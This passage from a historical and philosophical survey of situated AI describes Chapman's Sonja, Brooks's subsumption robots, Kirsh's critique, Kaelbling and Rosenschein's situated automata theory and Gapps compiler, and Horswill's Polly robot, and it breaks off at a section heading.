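Chapman's next program, Sonja, was the subject of his thesis and can take advice from an onlooker. It plays Amazon, a game he based on the arcade game Gauntlet. The player controls a woman warrior who explores a dungeon, collects useful objects such as amulets and knives, and shoots at ghosts and demons. Sonja can play without help, at the level of a competent beginner. Like Pengi, it has a central circuit and a simulated visual system. The visual system has eight markers. Sonja can also draw lines and rays across the scene and fill in regions with "colours".

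Chapman got the idea of using instructions from watching people in video arcades. He transcribed about an hour of their talk, some three hundred remarks averaging about five words each. Sonja's instructions resemble these remarks, but the adviser has to stop the game and type them. The program recognises a few dozen instructions and does almost no parsing. Each instruction sets one or more *instruction buffers*, memory cells that keep a request active until Sonja has carried it out or abandoned it.

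Instructions influence Sonja's choice among actions that it can already perform and that make sense at the time, but they cannot force it to do anything. Chapman had seen players in arcades treat advice the same way. Players told to turn left when there was a wall on their left would wait for the next junction, and one player who came under fire there ignored the advice for a while longer.

### "The other one" and "on your left"

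In Chapman's main example, the amazon is outside a room that contains two amulets, and a third amulet lies next to her. Sonja has already put a marker on the third amulet and is heading for it when the onlooker types "Go in and get the amulet."

This sets three buffers: one for finding an amulet, one for the condition that it is in a room, and one for picking it up. The marked amulet is not in a room, so Sonja resumes its visual search and moves the marker to the lower of the two amulets in the room. Sonja fills in the empty space around it with colour to check that the amulet is inside the room, then examines the gaps in the wall to find the doorway. "The amulet" now refers to whatever is under that marker, and Sonja will use the same marker to guide the amazon to it.

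On the way, the amazon kills a ghost that comes too close. A demon is blocking the doorway, and the onlooker types "Use a knife." In Amazon, a knife can either open a locked door or kill a monster. Because Sonja is already fighting the demon, it takes "use" to mean "kill the monster" and throws the knife.

Inside the room, the amazon turns towards the lower amulet, but the onlooker had meant the upper one and types "No, the other one!" Normally the search ends when the marker is on a suitable amulet, but this instruction makes the search continue, and Sonja finds the upper amulet. If Sonja had been going to a stairwell, the same words would have made it look for another stairwell. When Sonja is following several instructions at once, it looks for a replacement for everything they mentioned, a choice Chapman admitted was arbitrary.

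The players he recorded often said "this one" and "that one". "This one" usually meant the thing near the speaker's figure on the screen, and "that one" the thing near the listener's. Sonja ignores such words, so "the stairs" and "those stairs" have the same effect. It does distinguish "On your left!" from "On the left!", which means the left side of the screen. For "On your left!", it works out which way is left from the direction the amazon is facing, then extends a ray from the amazon to that side. It puts a marker on a demon that the ray hits, then turns the amazon and shoots. The search fails if the demon is too far out of line for the ray to hit.

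Sonja has no representation of the person addressed as "you". The word "your" only selects a buffer that measures direction from the amazon's heading instead of from the screen. Sonja finds the amazon by her size and shape, so Sonja's connection to the figure it controls is an unarticulated constituent, as with Pengi and its penguin.

Sonja complains about an instruction only when it finds nothing that fits, and it then drops the instruction. Its replies include "WHAT amulet?", "Go in WHERE?" and "I haven't GOT a knife!" The onlooker cannot answer, and Sonja will not fetch a knife even when one is in view. If several things fit, it chooses one without asking and leaves the onlooker to correct it.

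This works as well as it does partly because Amazon is an easy game to talk about. Its amulets are interchangeable, so the nearest is usually the right one. In Pengo, an ice cube could be a weapon, a threat or part of a wall depending on what was around it, and Chapman regretted forgetting this when he chose Amazon. He was also the only person who had advised Sonja, and he conceded that he understood the program too well to judge how it would seem to others.

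Chapman had expected choosing between actions to be hard, but it was easy once Sonja could see what was in front of it. Most of the work went into vision, and he spent more than half of his programming time on getting the amazon around the maze. Sonja could pass simple obstacles and enter and leave rooms. In most other situations it spun the amazon on the spot, so he redesigned the maze to contain only obstacles it could handle.

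### Are such programs symbolic after all?

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argued that programs like Chapman's are thoroughly symbolic, although the programs' supporters presented them as an alternative to symbolic AI. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, meaning that the system can use the pattern to access an object and affect it or be affected by it. They also argued that symbolic systems don't always have to plan, since a perceived pattern can trigger an action directly.

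By that definition, the three-bit numbers Pengi uses to select markers are symbols, because each gives the circuit access to something on the board. Sonja's instruction buffers qualify even more clearly, since one stores the type of monster to attack.

Agre (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Symbolic Worldview*. His later writing suggests where he thought the difference lay. In 1997 he still held that entities are roles in an activity, not symbols in the mind, as Masís (2014) recounts in *Making AI Philosophical Again*. In *Situated Action*, a reply with the same main title as the article it answered, Clancey (1993) called it a category error to confuse symbols inside a system with those outside it.

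Much of this disagreement is about the word "symbol". If any pattern that gives access to an object counts, then Pengi and Sonja are symbolic, but that definition does not distinguish a name like BEE-34 from a marker that moves to whichever bee is nearest. Vera and Simon also made the more substantial claim that these systems had doubtful prospects for complex tasks. Sonja is mixed evidence, because it handled a richer game than Pengi and some simple language, but every new ability required more wiring by hand.

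### Relevance fixed in advance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, objected to Pengi from the opposite direction in 2007. He and Agre both drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that in everyday activity people deal with things mainly through what they are for. On this view, a tool in use is an invitation to act rather than an object with a function attached. Masís reports that Dreyfus credited Agre with understanding this better than Dreyfus himself had. But Dreyfus thought that Agre lost this insight in turning it into a program, because he "objectified both the functions and their situational relevance for the agent." Pengi's designers had decided when an ice cube mattered and what to do about it, and the program could not revise those decisions through experience.

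This is true of Pengi, as Chapman had acknowledged. Sonja goes a little further, because an instruction can make it attend to something it would have overlooked. But it can use only advice about the present situation, and does not retain it afterwards. One of the players Chapman recorded advised another to turn before going around corners. Sonja could not use this tip, which was meant for the rest of the game.

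Chapman tried to build a learning program, WOMBAT, to play a video game called Robots. It combined symbolic search, generalisation from explained examples and learning from successive predictions of success, but it did not work. He also suspected that visual operators like Sonja's would be hard to learn to use. The meaning of an operator's output often depends on what the circuit had it do a moment earlier, so a learner would have to discover which operations to request as well as how to use the results.

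## Brooks's robots: avoiding obstacles, collecting cans, following people

Rodney Brooks's robots relied on physical sensors, unlike Pengi, Blockhead and Sonja, which had only simulated vision. Brooks started building them at MIT in late 1984, and *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) sets out the rules his group followed. The robots had to run in ordinary rooms around the laboratory at roughly human speed, and keep working when visitors walked through, the furniture or lighting changed, or their sensors drifted out of calibration.

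Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey and Stanford's Cart, could not have met these demands. These planning robots were extremely slow, although they used the most powerful computers available and worked in mostly static surroundings that researchers had partly arranged for them. Perception and model-building took most of the computing time, and planning took little. The only thing that changed around the Cart was the angle of the sun, but even this made it fail because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position.

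Brooks's robots repeatedly consulted their sensors instead of a model of the world. Brooks (1990) justified this in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* by saying that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and includes every detail. He saw deictic representation as a formal version of the same idea.

### Allen's three layers

Brooks called his design the *subsumption architecture*. A program consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour. The designer gets the lowest layer working first, then adds others on top. Each layer is a network of small *finite-state machines*, devices that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out.

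Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes, and odometry, a running estimate of how far it had travelled. Its lowest layer kept it from hitting things. The layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object that returned it, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. It added these forces and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away.

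Suppose that a person is standing one metre east of Allen and a wall is two metres to the north, with nothing else in range. If a force has strength 1 at one metre, the person pushes Allen west with strength 1 and the wall pushes it south with strength 1/4. Writing east and north as the two coordinates, the sum is

$$(-1,\ 0) + (0,\ -0.25) = (-1,\ -0.25),$$

so Allen moves west and slightly south. If the person and the wall were both three times as far away, the total would be only a ninth as strong, and with a threshold of, say, 0.2, Allen would stay where it was.

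The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random heading and added it to the forces from the obstacles. If the heading is north with strength 1, the new sum is $(-1,\ 0.75)$, and Allen goes north-west, partly following the heading and partly retreating from the person.

This result replaced the lowest layer's own command by *suppression*. A machine in an upper layer sends messages into a side connection on one of the lower layer's wires. Each message blocks the wire's normal traffic and travels on in its place, as if it had come from the original source. A machine can also *inhibit* a wire, which blocks the traffic without replacing it. In most of the robots the block lasted for two ticks of a 0.04-second clock, so when an upper layer stopped sending messages, the lower layer regained control in less than a tenth of a second. Allen's stopping reflex ran unchanged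 throughout.

The third layer used the sonars to look for distant places and sent Allen towards them. Its heading suppressed the random one, but Allen still added the obstacle forces afterwards. If Allen is heading east with strength 1 when the person steps into its path, the heading and the person's push cancel, leaving only the wall's push of $(0,\ -0.25)$, and Allen slides south. Half a metre further on, the person's push is weaker and points in a different direction, so Allen begins to move east again and gets round the person without planning a path. Without the wall, the forces would cancel completely, and Allen would stand still until the person moved or an error in the readings sent it to one side.

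Allen often did not go where its third layer sent it, so that layer had to monitor the robot's actual progress by odometry and correct the heading. Unlike the two lower layers, it therefore kept some information about the robot's own movement, which amounts to a very small self-model.

Brooks reported, without giving figures, that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. He added that Shakey could certainly not have done what Allen did, which is true, but Allen could not have pushed a particular block into a particular room, as Shakey did.

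Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry showed how little hardware such a program needs. Their three layers fitted on a single chip of 256 gates, and every signal was one bit. The top layer drove the car towards any moving object it detected, while the bottom layer stopped the car when something in front was too close. The cars therefore followed moving objects at a short distance, although no signal represented that distance.

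### How Herbert picked up a can

Herbert was a more ambitious robot, with an arm, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles and a laser system that measured depth across a 60-degree view out to about 12 feet. Jonathan Connell programmed it to roam the offices and take empty soda cans off people's desks. The arm alone used fifteen behaviours. Brooks found it remarkable that none of Herbert's behaviours sent messages to the others. Each received sensor readings and issued commands, and an arbitration network determined which commands reached the motors.

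In a conventional robot, the part that found a can would enter its position in a world model, and the part that controlled the arm would look it up. Herbert managed without this exchange:

1. The can finder drove the robot until its arm was lined up with something shaped like a soda can.
2. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to move.
3. Sensors on the hand located the can, and the arm moved the hand until the can was between its two fingers.
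4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

The arm's behaviours had a signal for stopped wheels but none for "there is a can in front of me". Stopped wheels indicated a can only because it was normally the can finder that stopped the robot beside a desk. The can was an unarticulated constituent of that signal, and the connection between them depended on the rest of the robot as well as the office.

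The same arrangement let a person hand Herbert a can. The can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm retracted, even though Herbert had not found the can. Brooks saw this as a benefit of Herbert having no internal expectations about what would happen next. The robot could take advantage of lucky accidents, cope with many kinds of cluttered desk and respond at once to anything on a collision course with it.

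This makes it harder to say what Herbert's goal was. In an office where the can-shaped things on desks are empty soda cans, "collecting empty cans" describes its behaviour well. But the hand would also close on a stapler placed between its fingers. The can finder detected a shape, so a pencil holder of the right size would presumably attract the robot too. Brooks mentions no sensor for telling an empty can from a full one. If somebody held the robot still in a corridor, the arm would probably start searching the air. These are inferences from his description of the wiring, but they suggest that collecting empty cans was an implicit goal, which several separate reflexes achieved only in the right kind of office.

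### A robot that followed a flamingo

Ian Horswill and Brooks built a robot that followed moving objects by sight, using two unreliable visual processes. One tracked a single blob in the camera image and often lost it. The other detected motion but produced many false signals, especially when the robot was moving. The motion detector gave the tracker a blob to start with, and the robot moved to keep that blob at a fixed place in the image. When one process failed, the robot relied on the other.

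The combination worked reliably. Brooks saw the robot chase a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug moved by hand. It also followed a blue radio-controlled car across a blue floor and a grey notebook across a grey carpet, so the target did not have to stand out in colour.

In Agre's terms, the robot's behaviour concerned one entity, the-thing-I-am-following, and anything that moved could be that thing. The same program worked for trash cans and flamingos, so this is another case of passive transfer, this time on a real robot with poor vision.

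Unlike Pengi's markers, this tracker kept losing its target and restarting wherever it next detected motion. If the toy car had crossed in front of the flamingo, the robot could easily have switched to following the car, and the program would not have registered the change. The switch would matter only if the robot's job was to follow the flamingo in particular, rather than just to follow something. An observer who had seen it follow only the flamingo could not have told which job it was doing.

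### Walking without a model of the body

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram and walked over rough ground. A conventional controller would keep a model of the robot's position and posture. A path planner would issue commands in terms of that model, and further steps would turn these into movements for each leg.

Genghis had no such model of its whole body, or even of a single leg. It had twelve motors, and different parts of the network controlled the motors of the same leg. Each motor's controller received messages from many places and passed them on without trying to combine them. Brooks's group built the network by adding one ability at a time and never changed the parts that already worked:

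- The first layers made the robot stand up, then walk without any sensing.
- Force sensors on the legs let it adapt to rough ground and lift a leg over an obstacle.
- An inclinometer, which measures tilt, inhibited the adaptation to rough ground in situations where it would not help.
- Two whiskers allowed it to lift its feet over things before stepping on them.
- Six heat sensors made it walk only when people were present, and then made it follow them by changing how far the legs on each side swung back.

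Leaving out the self-model saved the designers from working out the geometry of the legs and converting between coordinate systems. Brooks believed that the distributed control also explained the robot's sure footing on rough ground. This is plausible, but he did not report a comparison with a centrally controlled robot that had the same legs. The network also depended on the body his group built it for. If somebody had mounted one motor backwards, the wiring would have had to change, because there was no description of the leg to correct.

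Brooks called the people Genghis followed "cooperative". He also described the robot's top layer more exactly, as following a moving source of infrared radiation. In his laboratory the source was a person, but elsewhere it might be a dog.

### Brooks on goals and representations

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence without Representation*, claimed that a robot can behave intelligently without any explicit representation of the world or of its own intentions. He allowed that each layer has an implicit purpose, and held that the purpose of the whole robot is implicit in the purposes of its higher layers, but he denied that a central process chooses among explicit goals. He described the robot as "a collection of competing behaviors" and held that an observer sees a coherent pattern in what it does and attributes central control to it. *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013), a blog post, likens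 this passage to Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks wrote that he rejected AI's traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but that a robot could still have partial models of the world. Many readers took him to be rejecting representation altogether, a criticism he called invalid. Jordanous quotes his reply in a later historical study, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020). Brooks also pointed out that his robots could retain information from one moment to the next, so they were not limited to reacting to their present sensor readings.

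This position is more moderate than his slogans suggest, though his claim about goals fits some of his robots better than others. It fits Herbert, in which no signal stood for a collected can. But Allen's third layer held a desired heading and compared the robot's progress with it. That heading stood for a result the layer acted to bring about, much as a thermostat's setting stands for a temperature. Allen therefore represented a goal, even if, as Brooks could reply, nothing in it reasoned about the heading or weighed it against alternatives.

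### What happens in unfamiliar surroundings

When Brooks gave talks, people often bet him that some particular change to a robot's surroundings would make it do the wrong thing. Brooks called the habit of testing systems on obscure cases "puzzlitis". He argued that such cases seldom arise and that the extra machinery for handling them makes a robot less robust overall. Ignoring them is reasonable for a designer with limited time. But an artificial change, even a rare one, can also reveal what a robot was pursuing, as moving the water cooler did for Agre's friend.

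In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks predicted that his robots' performance would decline gradually as their surroundings became less like those in which his group had debugged the layers. Each layer depends on only a few features of its surroundings, so a change should disable some layers and leave others working. A robot that relies on one central model could fail completely when that model is wrong.

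Allen's design partly supports this. If its wheels slipped on a polished floor, the odometry would be wrong and the third layer would steer the robot to the wrong places, but the robot would still wander and avoid obstacles. However, all three layers depended on the sonars, so soft furnishings that absorbed sound would make them all fail at once, including the layer that prevented collisions. Brooks also acknowledged that an upper layer may rely on the layers below it, in which case damage to a lower layer also affects the layers above it.

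The prediction also concerns how well the layers work rather than what they achieve. In an office full of can-shaped pencil holders, every part of Herbert would work as designed. The robot would find the pencil holders, line itself up, close its hand and carry them away, with no decline in performance to alert its owner.

Brooks was more worried about the surroundings where people test robots. He warned in the same essay that a component developed in a simplified world can easily come to rely on the simplifications. Other components then rely on that one, until the whole system depends on the simplified world in ways nobody intended. When the designers move it to the real world, they have to rebuild every part. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he admitted that using a physical robot does not remove this danger, since researchers can simplify a real room too, and that "it may be very hard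 in some cases to identify such self delusions".

Brooks's group tested its robots in unmodified rooms, except for small legged planetary rovers, for which it built an imitation lunar surface. An unmodified office is a demanding place to test a robot, but it is still a familiar setting, with flat floors and desks at a standard height.

### Toto's map

Maja Matarić's robot Toto shows that even Brooks's group came to need more than reaction. Toto had twelve sonars and a compass. Its lower layers avoided collisions and followed walls, and a middle layer recognised landmarks such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter. Above these was a set of identical behaviours that did not initially represent any landmark. When Toto came to a new landmark, one of these behaviours began to represent it and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks.

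As Toto moved, the behaviour for its current location became the most active. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on the robot. Activation then spread through the links from the behaviour for the destination. At each place, Toto used the activation arriving there to choose where to go next, without any part of the robot holding a complete route.

Matarić then programmed Toto to predict which landmark should come next, so that it could recover its place on the map after getting lost. She also added a rough estimate of position, calculated from compass headings over time, which greatly reduced the ambiguity in building and using the map. Two corridors in different parts of a building can produce the same sonar readings and yet call for different turns. This problem is called *perceptual aliasing*. The robot needs some record of how it got there, because its current readings can't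 distinguish the two corridors.

Brooks said that Toto had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. He emphasised that the map consisted of active behaviours rather than a central data structure. This made the engineering different, but the map was still a world model, and the activity that marked Toto's location was a self-model. Toto also had an explicit goal, because the behaviour from which activation spread represented its destination.

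Toto even had something like objective representation. The behaviour for a particular corridor still stood for that corridor when the robot was at the other end of the building. To return to a particular corridor, a robot needs some way of telling it apart from the others, whereas it can avoid a wall just by responding to the wall beside it. Matarić built the machinery for this representation by hand, whereas later navigation agents developed their maps through training.

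### Kirsh's case for concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh had raised the same issue in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply to Brooks written before most of these robots were complete. He asked whether 97 per cent of human activity could take place without concepts, as he understood Brooks to claim. By a concept he meant more than a signal that varies with something in the world. An agent with the concept of red can recognise that apples and paint can both be red, and an agent with a concept of a person can recognise somebody it has met before.

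Kirsh conceded that people do many things by perception alone, and gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle. A player needs to know only whether this piece fits here, and one correct placement never spoils another. Most cues for such tasks are agent-centred, such as what is nearby or to one's right. But perception alone works only if the present scene contains enough of these cues and no action that looks right leads to disaster later.

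Kirsh's argument about reidentifying things starts from Brooks's preference for acting over planning. A robot that does not look ahead will sometimes go the wrong way and have to retrace its steps, so it has to recognise places it has already passed. On the way back it sees them from the other side, and a stored image from its earlier viewpoint will not match. Kirsh concluded that the robot needs a record that does not depend on its viewpoint. Toto's map is evidence that he was right about this need. It also shows that a network of simple machines can meet the need, at least for places, without passing around anything that looks like a sentence. This is compatible with Kirsh's view, since he allowed that a system might have concepts without language-like symbols inside it.

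He made a similar argument about prediction. Finite-state machines can anticipate the future when the present scene indicates what will happen next. When many outcomes are possible and call for different actions, the agent has to weigh them together. Even making tea for guests involves checking beforehand that there are enough cups and loading the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Information from other people adds another difficulty. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident, you expect to see them on crutches and can recognise them from a distance. This requires a lasting record of the friend that the news can change while the friend is out of sight, and Sonja had nowhere to store one.

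In discussing learning, Kirsh imagined a robot that recognises a Coke can by a red streak and a shiny circular surface. It couldn't apply its skill to a coffee cup, which has neither. Passive transfer works without effort only when the new thing triggers the same signal as the old one. Herbert's hand could close on a cup as readily as on a can, since its beam responded to anything, but a can finder that looked for the shape of a can would never have taken the robot to the cup.

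Kirsh also doubted that robots like these could manage many desires. He compared them to somebody who opens the refrigerator and chooses what to eat based on what is there and which urge is strongest at the moment. This method works for hunger and thirst, but it does not explain how someone could turn down an unpleasant breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch. He argued that an agent has to represent the two outcomes and compare them to make that choice.

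Several of these arguments rest on Kirsh's difficulty in seeing how a robot could manage otherwise, not on a demonstration that it couldn't. Brooks answered objections of this kind by saying that nobody faults a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that his approach deserved as much time to develop as its rival. He rejected the suggestion that robots would eventually need a conventional reasoning system on top of the reactive one. But he listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and he admitted that designers who relied on useful behaviour emerging from simple parts had "expectations without hard proofs".

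Kirsh had described such an expectation in detail. A robot might recognise doors from two features, a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. This would be quick and would work from any angle, as long as the robot stayed upright and nobody installed a new kind of door. The robot's circuitry would contain the test for corners but not the conditions that made the test reliable. Only the designer, if anyone, would know those conditions unless somebody wrote them down, as Horswill later did for a robot called Polly.

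## Stating what a robot takes for granted: Rex, Gapps and Polly

To write down the conditions a robot relies on, a designer needs a precise account of what the signals inside it mean. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed one at SRI in the mid-1980s and called it *situated automata theory*. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) proposed judging what a machine knows by how its state relates to the state of its surroundings over time. The usual view in AI was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1986) showed that, on Rosenschein's approach, a machine can satisfy the laws of a standard logic of knowledge without storing any formulas.

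### When a state carries information

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), treat the world as two coupled machines, the agent and its environment, each of which changes state in response to signals from the other. Let $S$ be the set of states of the whole world that the background assumptions allow, and let $x$ be some variable inside the agent, such as a bit. In state $s$, $x$ carries the information that $p$ if $p$ is true in every allowed state where $x$ has the same value as in $s$:

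$$s \models K(x,p) \iff \text{for all } t \in S,\ \text{if } x(t)=x(s) \text{ then } t \models p.$$

Suppose a robot has a sonar and a bit $x$ that is 1 when an echo returns within six milliseconds. Sound travels about two metres in that time, so $x$ is 1 when something that reflects sound is within a metre. What a designer can infer about walls from $x$ depends on what else the robot could meet.

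| Background assumption | $x=1$ carries | $x=0$ carries |
|---|---|---|
| All walls reflect sound, and nothing else does | There is a wall ahead | There is no wall ahead |
| All walls and filing cabinets reflect sound, and nothing else does | There is a wall or a cabinet ahead | There is neither ahead |
| Only walls reflect sound, but curtains on some walls absorb it | There is a wall ahead | Nothing about whether there is a wall |

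The circuit is the same in all three rows. If somebody wheels a filing cabinet into a room that had only walls, the bit still comes on and makes the robot turn, but it no longer carries the information that there is a wall ahead. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to avoid collisions, since it should turn away from a cabinet too. But if it counts walls to work out which room it is in, the count will be wrong, and nothing inside the robot will indicate this. The wall was an unarticulated constituent of the bit, and the assumption about echoes connected them.

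The definition is useful to a designer, but it is a strange account of what a machine knows. Unlike a stored sentence, information in this sense cannot be false, because the actual state $s$ is one of the states in which $p$ has to hold. If an assumption fails, the designer was wrong about what information the bit carried. The bit also carries every logical consequence of that information, without the machine doing any inference. It even carries the background assumptions, since these hold in every allowed state. In the first row, both values of $x$ carry the information that only walls reflect sound, although nothing in the robot would be different if this were false.

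It also allows no exceptions. If a stray echo turns the bit on with no wall present in even one allowed state, then $x=1$ does not carry the information that there is a wall ahead, however rare stray echoes are. Proofs about a real sonar therefore have to assume that some of its noise never occurs.

The allowed states depend on what the agent does as well as on its surroundings. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the more a designer constrains the rest of the system, the more information a given signal carries. For example, the stopped wheels that set Herbert's arm moving indicated a can only because of how the rest of the robot behaved. They thought that designing perception and action together in this way, as Brooks did, tended to produce very specific behaviours that could not be recombined. They preferred a separate perception component whose results could serve many purposes. But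 a perception component that has to be right whatever the rest of the robot does cannot infer a can from stopped wheels, so it may need more sensing or computation to get the same information.

### Compiling a goal into a circuit

Kaelbling and Rosenschein built programming languages on this theory. *Rex* lets a programmer describe a digital circuit in a Lisp-like notation. The circuit produces an output on every cycle, so the robot's response time has a fixed limit. *Ruler* and *Gapps* run on top of Rex. Ruler is for the perception component, which holds all the memory, and Gapps is for the action component, which has none.

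Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, explains how Gapps works. The programmer states a top-level goal of one of three basic types, or a combination of them:

- *do(a)*: perform action *a* now.
- *ach(p)*: make *p* true as soon as possible.
- *maint(p)*: keep *p* true for as long as possible.

The programmer also supplies rules that reduce one goal to another. One of Kaelbling's rules reduces being at a place to facing it, if the robot is not yet facing it, and otherwise to moving toward it. Suppose the programmer adds two more rules, which reduce facing the place to running the wheels in opposite directions and moving toward it to running both wheels forward. Given the goal of being at the office, the compiler keeps applying rules until only conditions and actions remain:

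| Condition | Left wheel | Right wheel | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not facing the office | −100 | 100 | anything |
| Facing the office | 200 | 200 | anything |

If the programmer also wants the robot to say hello, the compiler pairs each line of this program with each line of the greeting program and merges the actions. This works because driving doesn't set the speech output. When both programs set the same output, the compiler adds a test that allows the pair only if the values agree. Merging fails when no action serves both goals, as when a robot has to get a hammer from one room and a saw from another. For this case, Kaelbling writes a special rule that sends the robot to the closer tool first and makes it keep hold of that tool while getting the other.

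Finally, the compiler turns the program into a circuit that tests the conditions and outputs the action for the first one that is true. The circuit for the office contains a test of direction and some wheel speeds, but no statement that the robot should be at the office and no signal that represents being there. As in Pengi, the goal is implicit, but here somebody wrote it down before a program removed it, so a record of it exists outside the machine. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a fixed goal of this kind "nothing more than a specification" and consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute it to the agent.

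The record guarantees less than it might seem to. Kaelbling proved the compiler correct in the sense that whenever one of the program's conditions is true, the corresponding action "leads to" the goal. But an action leads to an achievement goal if it is merely consistent with the goal's eventually coming true. With the fixed wheel speeds above, the robot would drive through the office, turn round and drive through it again, and every action would pass this test. Kaelbling would have preferred to require actual progress, but found no good definition of it that applied in every domain.

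Gapps does no planning while the robot runs. Kaelbling accepted this because she agreed with Agre and Chapman that most activity is routine.

### Goals that change while the robot runs

A robot that takes requests needs a goal that can change without recompiling. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define such goals through information. They assume one fixed top-level goal, $N$, which they call Nirvana, and say that a variable has the goal $p$ if it carries the information that $p$ would bring about $N$:

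$$G(x,p) = K(x,\ p \rightarrow N).$$

Under this definition, an agent loses information when it commits to a subgoal. In their example, a hungry agent has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. Suppose one of its circuits passes on the same signal whether the left drawer holds the apple or is empty. The signal no longer carries the information that opening the left drawer would provide food, which amounts to committing the agent to the right drawer.

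Under this definition, a register's goal can change while the behaviour it is supposed to explain stays the same. Suppose $N$ is that the robot is in whichever room called it last, and pressing the button in room 3 puts a 3 in a register. With the buttons wired correctly, a 3 in the register has the goal of being in room 3, and the circuit drives the robot there. Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires from rooms 3 and 4. A call from room 4 then puts a 3 in the register, and a 3 still drives the robot to room 3. By the definition, however, the register now has the goal of being in room 4, because that is what would bring about $N$.

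A designer can use situated automata theory to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not to find out which assumptions a working robot depends on. Brooks had warned that such dependencies are easy to miss, and Horswill set out to identify them in Polly.

### How Polly found the floor

Polly patrolled the seventh floor of the MIT AI Laboratory and offered tours to people who stood in front of it. It asked them to accept by waving a foot, because its camera pointed downward and captured only their legs. It then led them along the corridors, filling silences with prepared remarks such as "By the way, I don't understand anything I'm saying" and making others about the places it recognised.

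Horswill (1994), in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, describes Polly in full. The robot cost less than $20,000 and did nearly all its computing on one signal processor. Fifteen times a second, it took a black-and-white image of 64 by 48 pixels and computed a set of signals from it. Many of these were yes-or-no, such as whether the way ahead was blocked or whether there was a left turn. The signals are close to aspects in Agre's sense, and one of the procedures that computes them is called "derived-aspects".

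Polly found free floor as follows:

1. It smoothed the image slightly to remove camera noise.
2. It marked every pixel whose brightness differed enough from that of its neighbours, which picked out edges and texture. It also marked very dark pixels, because edges are hard to detect in the dark.
3. In each column of the image, it counted upward from the bottom until it reached a marked pixel.
4. It used the count as a measure of how much free floor lay in that direction.

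The seventh floor had a plain carpet, so the unmarked pixels at the bottom of the image were normally carpet. Polly slowed down when the count in the middle of the image was low. In a corridor, it steered to balance the counts on the left and right and to center the point where the corridor's edges converged.

A pixel count can stand in for distance because points further away on a flat floor appear higher in a camera's image. For a level camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ below the horizon. If the camera is 0.6 metres up and $f$ is 50 pixels, the foot of a chair leg one metre away appears 30 pixels below the horizon, and at two metres it appears 15 pixels below. Polly's camera tilted downward, which changes the formula, but points further away on the floor still appear higher.

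The method gives the wrong distance if an obstacle does not touch the floor. With the same level camera, the edge of a shelf one metre away and 0.3 metres above the floor appears $50 \times (0.6-0.3)/1 = 15$ pixels below the horizon. The floor two metres away would appear at the same height in the image, so the robot would treat the shelf as twice as far away as it was.

### Deriving the simple mechanism from a general one

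Horswill calls the set of environments in which a system works its *habitat*. The habitat is usually larger than the system's home setting, since a robot may also work in places where nobody has tried it. A *habitat constraint* is a property of the environment that makes some simplification valid. To find the constraints behind Polly's vision, Horswill started with a more general system and changed it one step at a time, noting what each change required.

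The general system has two cameras. It matches features between their images, calculates the distance to each feature, and projects the results onto a plan of the floor. Three substitutions turn it into Polly's method:

- The robot only has to compare the free space on its left and right, so it does not need distances in metres. Any quantity that increases with distance will do.
- If all obstacles rest on a flat floor, height in the image is such a quantity, provided that the robot can tell floor from obstacle. Horswill calls this the *ground-plane constraint*.
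- If the carpet has no visible texture and the obstacles do, an edge detector can tell them apart. This is the *background-texture constraint*.

Each step preserves behaviour as long as its constraint holds. If $g$ is the general system, $s$ the specialised one, $H$ the habitat of each and $C_1, \ldots, C_n$ the constraints used along the way, then

$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap \cdots \cap C_n.$$

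The specialised system works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. It may also work in places where the general one does not. A system with two cameras has nothing to match on a blank carpet, so it has to assume that the floor continues smoothly between the features it can match. Horswill points out that the supposedly general system also had a hidden assumption, whereas Polly's method made use of the blankness.

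The derivation also shows what to change if the robot moves to a new environment. On a patterned carpet of a distinctive colour, a colour detector could replace the edge detector without other changes to the method, because the background-texture constraint is needed only to separate floor from obstacles. Horswill also proved that a suitable filter will work on a patterned carpet if the pattern is finer than the markings on the obstacles, the lighting is even and the camera is not too close.

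Horswill presented this as a way to analyse an existing robot, not to invent one. But his derivation connects each assumption to the piece of machinery that depends on it, whereas Pengi's designers had to recognise for themselves that a test relied on bees and penguins moving at the same speed.

### How well Polly ran

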